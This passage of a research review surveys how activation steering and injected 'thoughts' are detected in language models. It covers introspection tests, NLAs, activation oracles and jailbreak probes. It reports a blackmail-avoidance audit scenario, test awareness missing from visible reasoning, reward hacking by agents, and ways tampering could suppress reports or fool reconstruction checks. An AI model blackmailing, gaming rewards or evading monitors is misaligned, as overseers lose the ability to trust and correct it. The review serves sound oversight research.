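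$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ determines how large the change is. Suppose each activation has only three numbers. If the activation for "bread" is (4, 1, 2) and the average for other words is (1, 1, 3), subtracting the average gives the vector (3, 0, −1). With a strength of 2, adding this vector changes an activation of (2, 5, 1) to (8, 5, −1), and all later layers compute with the altered numbers.

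The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so in half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply. Control trials use the same prompt without an injection.

A vector for "bread" also makes the model more likely to talk about bread, so a model asked what it is thinking about could answer "bread" without having detected anything unusual. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect an injection before mentioning that concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials.

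Models did not report most injections. Weak injections often had no visible effect, and very strong ones made the output incoherent or dominated by the injected concept. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", and the model replied that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm.

The model's answers also depend on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the answer was yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, so a customer who asked this question would get many false alarms. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

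### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7%. Their rates of correctly naming the concept reached only 13.9% and 12.9%, even though the model judging the replies also accepted related words.

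Neither model made a false claim in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The detection rates also exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which strong injections often cause, so the models reported a smaller share of all injections than these rates indicate.

The wrong answers suggest that the models were mostly guessing the concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content of the injection, their wrong guesses should have resembled the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was.

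Lederman and Mahowald tried to change the model's ability to name the concept without changing its ability to detect the alteration. They replaced the model's original reply to the researcher's explanation, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." With this clue in plain text, correct naming by Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 points. Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models, and there were still no false claims in the control trials.

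In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later half of the network. Naming the concept therefore seems to depend partly on the vector continuing to push the model towards the word while it writes.

The timing fits this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply on average, while correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen's claim to have detected something was often clear from the first word.

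### A circuit that stops saying "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies which parts of Gemma 3 27B produce the answer. The researchers injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of them at the injection strength they usually used. They then analysed the later feed-forward layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a few active features to approximate a layer's computation rather than to reconstruct an activation.

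The proposed circuit has two stages. Features called gates, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No" by default. Features called evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, respond to changes in particular directions and reduce the activity of the gates. If they reduce it enough, the model answers "Yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these carriers act on a common set of gates.

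To test the gates, the researchers selected the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No". When they kept the injection in place but reset these features to their values without one, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, which made the model claim to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. The same interventions on the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had almost no effect.

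The evidence for the carriers is less precise. Disabling all of them roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate in six example concepts, as expected if the proposed circuit is right. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and disabling the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

Naming the injected concept uses largely different parts of the network. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. Resetting the gates lowered the rate of correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the end of the network. This evidence from inside a model supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of the two abilities.

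The base version of Gemma, before any chat training, reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of trials with an injection, so its answers were useless for detecting injections. Lindsey also found that base models couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial.

In public snapshots of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms were still common after training on example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. This brought false alarms close to zero while the model still detected a moderate share of injections. Training on only the better answer from each pair didn't have this effect. One interpretation is that preference training teaches the model to answer "no" reliably, and an injection can then override that answer.

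Chat training may also teach models to deny having internal states, which would hide some detections. When the researchers removed the direction responsible for Gemma's refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations throughout raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts without causing false alarms.

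The prompt can have an equally large effect, though not always a helpful one. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model accurate information about how it might detect injections raised detection from 0.3% to nearly 40%. For Llama 3.3 70B, similar information lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Could any disturbance produce a "yes"?

Many of these results could occur without any self-monitoring. Adding a large vector disturbs the network, and this may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including the one about injected thoughts.

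When a small model appears to detect changes to its activations, it can simply be shifting toward "YES" on every question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO". After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", it appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. These injections raised the score for "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on the detection question, but also by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost equal in size. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation for this model but cautions that much larger models may not have the problem.

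The larger models don't show this general bias. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers when injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 such questions, with 750 injections each. Apart from the few questions a model already answered with "yes", each model gave noticeably more "yes" answers to only one question. For Qwen, that question was whether it had a special interest in fruit, which may be connected to its guesses of "apple".

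The circuit study also rules out the explanation that a single "yes" direction controls the answer. If one did, a vector and its opposite could not both push the model towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection.

A harder control uses questions that resemble the injection test. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it had hands it could feel. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time. It also answered yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the real question at that layer, but they show that part of the detection rate arises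 because injection makes Qwen more likely to agree with strange claims.

They also showed Qwen a transcript involving another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no evidence about this, but it often said yes when its own activations contained an injection. At many layers, it said yes as often as when asked about itself. An earlier version of their paper treated a large gap between the two rates at some layers as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its internal states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that much of the gap came from prompt length, since a longer prompt about Qwen itself also lowered the detection rate.

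Tasks without a yes-or-no answer avoid the bias. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). So although the model completely failed the usual test, it can still use information about where an injection happened. This worked only for injections in early layers, and accuracy fell to chance for later ones.

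Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in the usual experiment, every trial with altered activations also has an unusual internal state. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushes the model towards a concept. Four open models often described these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models therefore seem to react to unusual states in general.

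Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate reports wouldn't prove self-monitoring. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is too long would detect many injections, but few people would say it introspects. For someone who only wants to detect tampering, this distinction matters less than the confusion between prompts and injections, because a harmless but strange prompt could cause a false alarm.

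### Training a model to detect steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, finetuned seven models to report when a concept had been injected into their activations and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections with new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% correctly. None of the models reported an injection in test trials that had none. Results varied widely across models, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

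Rivera and Africa explain why a network should be able to learn this. If the normal activations for a prompt form a bell-shaped cloud with covariance $\Sigma$, the best possible detector depends on

$$\alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This is the Mahalanobis length of the injected change, so an injection of a given size is easiest to detect in directions where normal activations vary least. The calculation uses only operations a network can learn, but it assumes that the injected vector is known in advance.

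The trained models depended heavily on this knowledge. Rivera and Africa computed vectors for concepts in other ways, gave them all the same length and measured how closely they pointed in the direction used for training:

| Method for computing the vector | Cosine with the training direction | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.000 | 89% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.856 | 91% |
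| Ridge regression probe | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

Training had thus produced a detector for one family of directions. The zero detection rate for random directions is partly deliberate, because an eighth of the training examples contained random vectors and Rivera and Africa counted ignoring them as correct. But someone tampering with a model needn't use a vector that represents a recognisable concept. A distance test run outside the model doesn't have this particular blind spot, since a large random vector also moves an activation in directions where normal activations hardly vary.

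Training a model to detect injections can also harm its other abilities. After this training, Gemma 2 9B detected 90.8% of injections with new concepts, but its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Slightly weakening the finetuning recovered part of this loss without reducing detection.

Detection training didn't make the models any better at resisting steering. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question. All five models in this test gave that answer more often after training, with Gemma's rate rising from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase occurred because the original models produced more nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer. The training also damaged safeguards. Without any steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with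 1% before.

### Reacting without reporting

A model's behaviour might show that something is wrong even if the model never reports an injection. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated one. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B a question about probability and steered it with a vector associated with body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

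Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer like this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of these cases. It therefore corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of steered replies, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. None of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering.

McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 sparse autoencoder features that were associated with whether an answer matched its question. Switching these features off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity reduced neither rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of the restarts and corrections still occur without them.

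The model may have restarted its answer only because the text it had already written was off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginning of steered answers into a new conversation and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in a matched comparison with steering. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, even if the model detects nothing unusual in its activations.

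The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The steering continues, so the model has to stay on topic despite it. On a scale of relevance, steered answers averaged 8.7 without any help and 30.4 when McKenzie and colleagues supplied a relevant opening of suitable length. Answers after the model's own correction averaged 54.5. Having relevant text to continue from thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or from the model's own correction being more helpful text to continue from.

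*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) altered the output of 19 open models instead of their activations. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model answered 100 factual questions for each of 101 substitute words.

After a replacement, every model gave lower probability to the next eight words or word pieces. The average drop ranged from a factor of 1.06 to a factor of 1.7 (0.06 to 0.54 nats). The models commented on the odd word in 1–46% of replies, but said that someone or something had substituted a word in less than 0.1%. The highest rate for any model was 1.3%. When a model explained the odd word, it usually invented an innocent cause, such as a typo by the user or a joke of its own.

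The models almost never reported tampering, partly because of the experiment's design. Nobody asked them about it, and a model that tried to name the missing word "the" would have had that word replaced too. The rise in surprise is also weak evidence of noticing, because any language model should find strange text harder to continue. But it does show that an outside observer who reads the probabilities can see a sign of tampering even when the reply doesn't mention it.

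### What a self-report adds to an outside detector

Self-reports are most useful to someone who can't read the activations, such as a customer who only receives text. They don't require a trusted set, and a correct report may also identify the injected concept, whereas an anomaly score only measures how unusual an activation is. Someone with the weights can check more reliably by running the same text through an unaltered copy of the model and subtracting its activations at the injected layer from the altered ones. The result is the added vector, apart from small rounding differences.

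Reading a model's activations directly can also reveal signals that are missing from its answer. For trials in which the model denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald applied the model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this increase. Injections didn't produce this pattern on unrelated questions. A detector that reads the middle layers might catch injections that the model fails to report.

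The main weakness of a self-report is that the altered network produces it, which is a special case of the problem with relying on a model to verify itself. Someone who can add one vector to the activations can also add another, or change individual features, to try to suppress the report. In the experiment on Gemma, the model stopped reporting most of the injections it would otherwise have detected when the researchers reset the gates, even though the injected concept remained in the activations.

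Lindsey found that altering a model's activations can make it accept inserted text as its own. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply to an unrelated request, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the reply an accident, but it accepted the reply as intentional when Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the inserted word.

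## Can a readable description of an activation be checked against the activation?

A model's report on its own activations comes with no measure of how much it leaves out. One way to measure this for any readable description is to rebuild the activation from the description alone and see how far the result is from the original.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

Sparse autoencoders, whose features some anomaly scores use as coordinates, make this round trip with a list of features. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's learned direction and adds the results to get the rebuilt activation $\hat h$. A common version of the training minimises

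$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild the activation exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on the third alone. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so using the third direction alone gives the lower loss.

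This loss does not require the features to be readable, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence that the feature values represent the activation well, but not that the names are accurate.

The rebuilt version always lacks part of the activation. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2024) found that such remainders aren't just noise, because a linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger dictionaries mostly did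 poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller remainder, with less linear structure that a dictionary could have captured.

The size of the error doesn't show how much the missing part affects the model's output. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. A rebuilt version of (10, 0) is 1 unit away but loses the only number those layers use, while (8, 1) is twice as far away and doesn't change the output. A stronger test is to replace the original activation with the rebuilt one and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Engels found that the part of the error no linear formula could predict caused a proportional share of this drop in prediction quality. But the test averages over many texts, so it could still miss the loss of a feature that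 only rarely affects the output.

### Replacing the features with English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which represent an activation with English text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two networks adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short passages about the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector.

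Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation as an embedding, so the researchers first finetune both networks on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

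They then train the two networks together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The verbaliser can't learn this way because its weights affect the error only through the discrete words it chooses. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

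In early experiments without the initial finetuning, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. So a description doesn't have to be readable, let alone true, to give a good reconstruction.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model did not blackmail him, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

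To measure this more systematically, they sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's transcripts and counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion. In seven of these 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The rate for ordinary programming sessions was 4% (2 of 50), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

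These rates depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would count about 5% of transcripts as test-aware. Changes between conditions are better evidence. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measured awareness, and steering it away lowered it. More realistic prompts lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried them. The method also misses cases, since in the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model expressed in its own text.

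Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of the prompt's artificiality or its benchmark-like format would respond to the same changes. This objection is especially strong for exam-style benchmarks, where recognising the format is enough to produce a description that names the benchmark. The audit is good evidence that the activations contain signs of a test that do not appear in the visible reasoning, but weaker evidence that they contain a belief about being tested.

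### Could the two networks share a private code?

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together, words in the descriptions could take on meanings that no human reader would guess. If "market" came to mean a forest, the reconstruction would be accurate even though the description was false.

Paraphrasing tests for this, because a private code should break when someone replaces the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) made similar changes to descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B:

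| Change to the description | Share of the reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The score therefore depends mostly on the description's ordinary meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reached a similar conclusion, although about 5% of its paraphrases changed the rebuilt activation considerably, for no reason a reader could see.

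Private codes appeared when Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction depended on both wrong words. Codes like this developed in all five standard training runs. To expose them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbaliser's output. The new reconstructor made little use of the coded words but still used the true ones. This test can detect a code even when the text reads well.

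### False details that cost almost nothing

False details are a more serious problem in the released NLAs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions from four of Anthropic's NLAs for open models with the source texts, and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. An NLA that the researchers trained themselves produced three different wrong names for a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell.

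The descriptions were still informative enough that another language model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Some of the claims counted as errors may be correct statements about the model's processing, which the source text can't confirm. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that descriptions from Anthropic's own NLA got general topics right about 64% of the time and specific details 24%.

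Training NLAs to rebuild activations doesn't necessarily remove false claims from their descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

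Denamganaï's experiments help explain why the reconstruction test has so little effect on false details. They used the reconstructor to compare an NLA's description with altered versions of it and with descriptions of other conversations. The original description was closer to the activation than the description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it was closer than a copy with one claim made false, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, this result is compatible with chance.

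The rebuilt activation was about 22° away from the true one. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. A move at exactly 90° would increase the error only to about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06°. The average increase from one false claim was also only 0.06°, far too little for the test to penalise reliably.

Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims and found that only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the method often missed information known to be in the activation. But the finding fits Denamganaï's, and both suggest that the score reflects the general subject much more than the details. Someone could exploit this to deceive a reader. In another experiment, choosing the false word that best preserved the score reduced the penalty by about 87% compared with a random false word.

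Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address this problem by giving more weight to themes and to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. Dingeto's partial remedy was to train a small language model to keep 64 chosen words readable by a probe. The probe detected false claims about these words with an AUROC of 0.95, even when the false words were chosen to preserve the reconstruction score. The extra training gave no advantage for other words.

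### What the remaining error can hide

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and that part could determine the model's behaviour. Editing a description and predicting the effect tests whether its content affects the model's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's original activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

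This is causal evidence for the description, but it doesn't test what the description leaves out, because the original activation stays in place. The edit had no effect on Opus 4.6 when the rebuilt activation replaced the whole original. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

A true and useful statement may also leave the squared error unchanged. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the noise makes "right" look like "up", "horizontal" helps. Flow-NLA kept most of the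 gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

### Testing against planted facts

Researchers can test whether descriptions contain the information an auditor needs by planting a fact in a model and looking for it in the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with activations that had an injected concept and with models trained to conceal a secret word. They also tested whether descriptions revealed the historical period of a text or a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem.

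All the scores rose early in training. Scores for secret words and injected concepts mostly kept rising, but scores for historical periods and mathematical methods later fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. An auditor therefore can't use the FVE to decide which version of an NLA is most informative. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but less sensitive to injected concepts. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

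*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took a more targeted approach, describing how the activations of models keeping a secret word differed from those of their original versions. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models tested.

A harder test used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Automated auditors with an NLA could identify this as the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, though according to The Decoder they succeeded in only 12% of attempts. The descriptions also depended on the layer. An NLA near the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while one at a later layer revealed only individual biases. If a description omits a fact, that is therefore weak evidence that the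 model doesn't represent it.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that such models work on tasks outside their training data and match or outperform other methods on auditing benchmarks. An oracle suits an auditor who already knows what to look for, but its answers can't be checked by reconstructing the activation from them, because even a correct answer such as "French" doesn't determine the activation's thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore have to judge oracles on cases where they know the right answer.

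Such cases can be misleading if the answer is also available from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could get from the original input. A fair test should therefore compare the results with those of a model that sees only the text. Bazzani and Mossing made this comparison for NLAs and found that Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself.

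The question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They consider unprompted NLA descriptions stronger evidence because no question suggests what to find.

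Other answers contain no obvious errors because they say very little. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a method that reduces invented answers by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. But this method can't detect information that the oracle consistently omits. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that finetuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, which tests on other concepts wouldn't reveal.

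## How reliable are activation checks in daily use?

The rarer faults are, the larger the share of a check's alarms that are false, and AUROC doesn't reflect this. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are faulty, and its check catches 95% of faulty requests and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The check raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

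For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% while the check still caught 95 faults. Raising the threshold achieves this only if almost no fault-free requests score as high as the faulty ones. The usual alternative is to run a second, slower check on the requests the first one flags. The second check examines only 10,094 requests and, if it has the same error rates as the first, leaves about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones.

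A fault that the first check misses never reaches the second, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low. If the first check flagged 5% of sound requests to catch 99 faults, the second would have five times as many requests to examine and would leave 94 true alarms and 500 false ones. These figures depend on the two checks making independent errors. If both flag the same harmless chemistry questions, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

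### Probes at Anthropic and Google

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks. The system used separate language models as classifiers, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe as a first check. The probe scores Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes, and a running average of these scores prevents a single odd token from raising an alarm. If the average exceeds a threshold, a classifier finetuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange, and a weighted average of both scores determines whether the system refuses. The probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token for a model with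 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In December 2025, the system ran on real traffic in "shadow" mode, where it records decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of traffic would have been wrongly refused.

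Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but they measured only 0.073% for the previous generation on production traffic. A two-stage system without a probe had an even lower rate, 0.036%. The probe more clearly reduces computation, since the new system needs about an eighth as much as that two-stage system.

The evidence on security is also weaker than it looks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the discovery rate for the two-stage system without a probe, we would expect 1.7 such attacks, so finding one doesn't show that the new system is harder to break. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

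In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google describe probes they developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. When choosing a threshold, they gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. They gave much less weight to a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

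The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a short harmful request hardly changes an average over that many. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt and classifies it.

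| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
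| Misses, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses, attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, and its weighted error is only slightly higher. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts, too many for a service to block prompts based on the probe's score alone. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the rest to the language model. With about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

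Neither classifier handles disguised attacks well. A language model disguised each request by rewriting it once as a story, so an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

### Monitoring for reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for instance by copying a memorised solution when the instructions forbid it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents.

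Goodfire found a direction associated with reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple, synthetic code examples. The internet texts that activate it most strongly include a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This supports the claim that the direction relates to gaming a measure, but it doesn't justify the word "know" in the title. Goodfire says its probes catch cases missed by language models that read an agent's written reasoning. It sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

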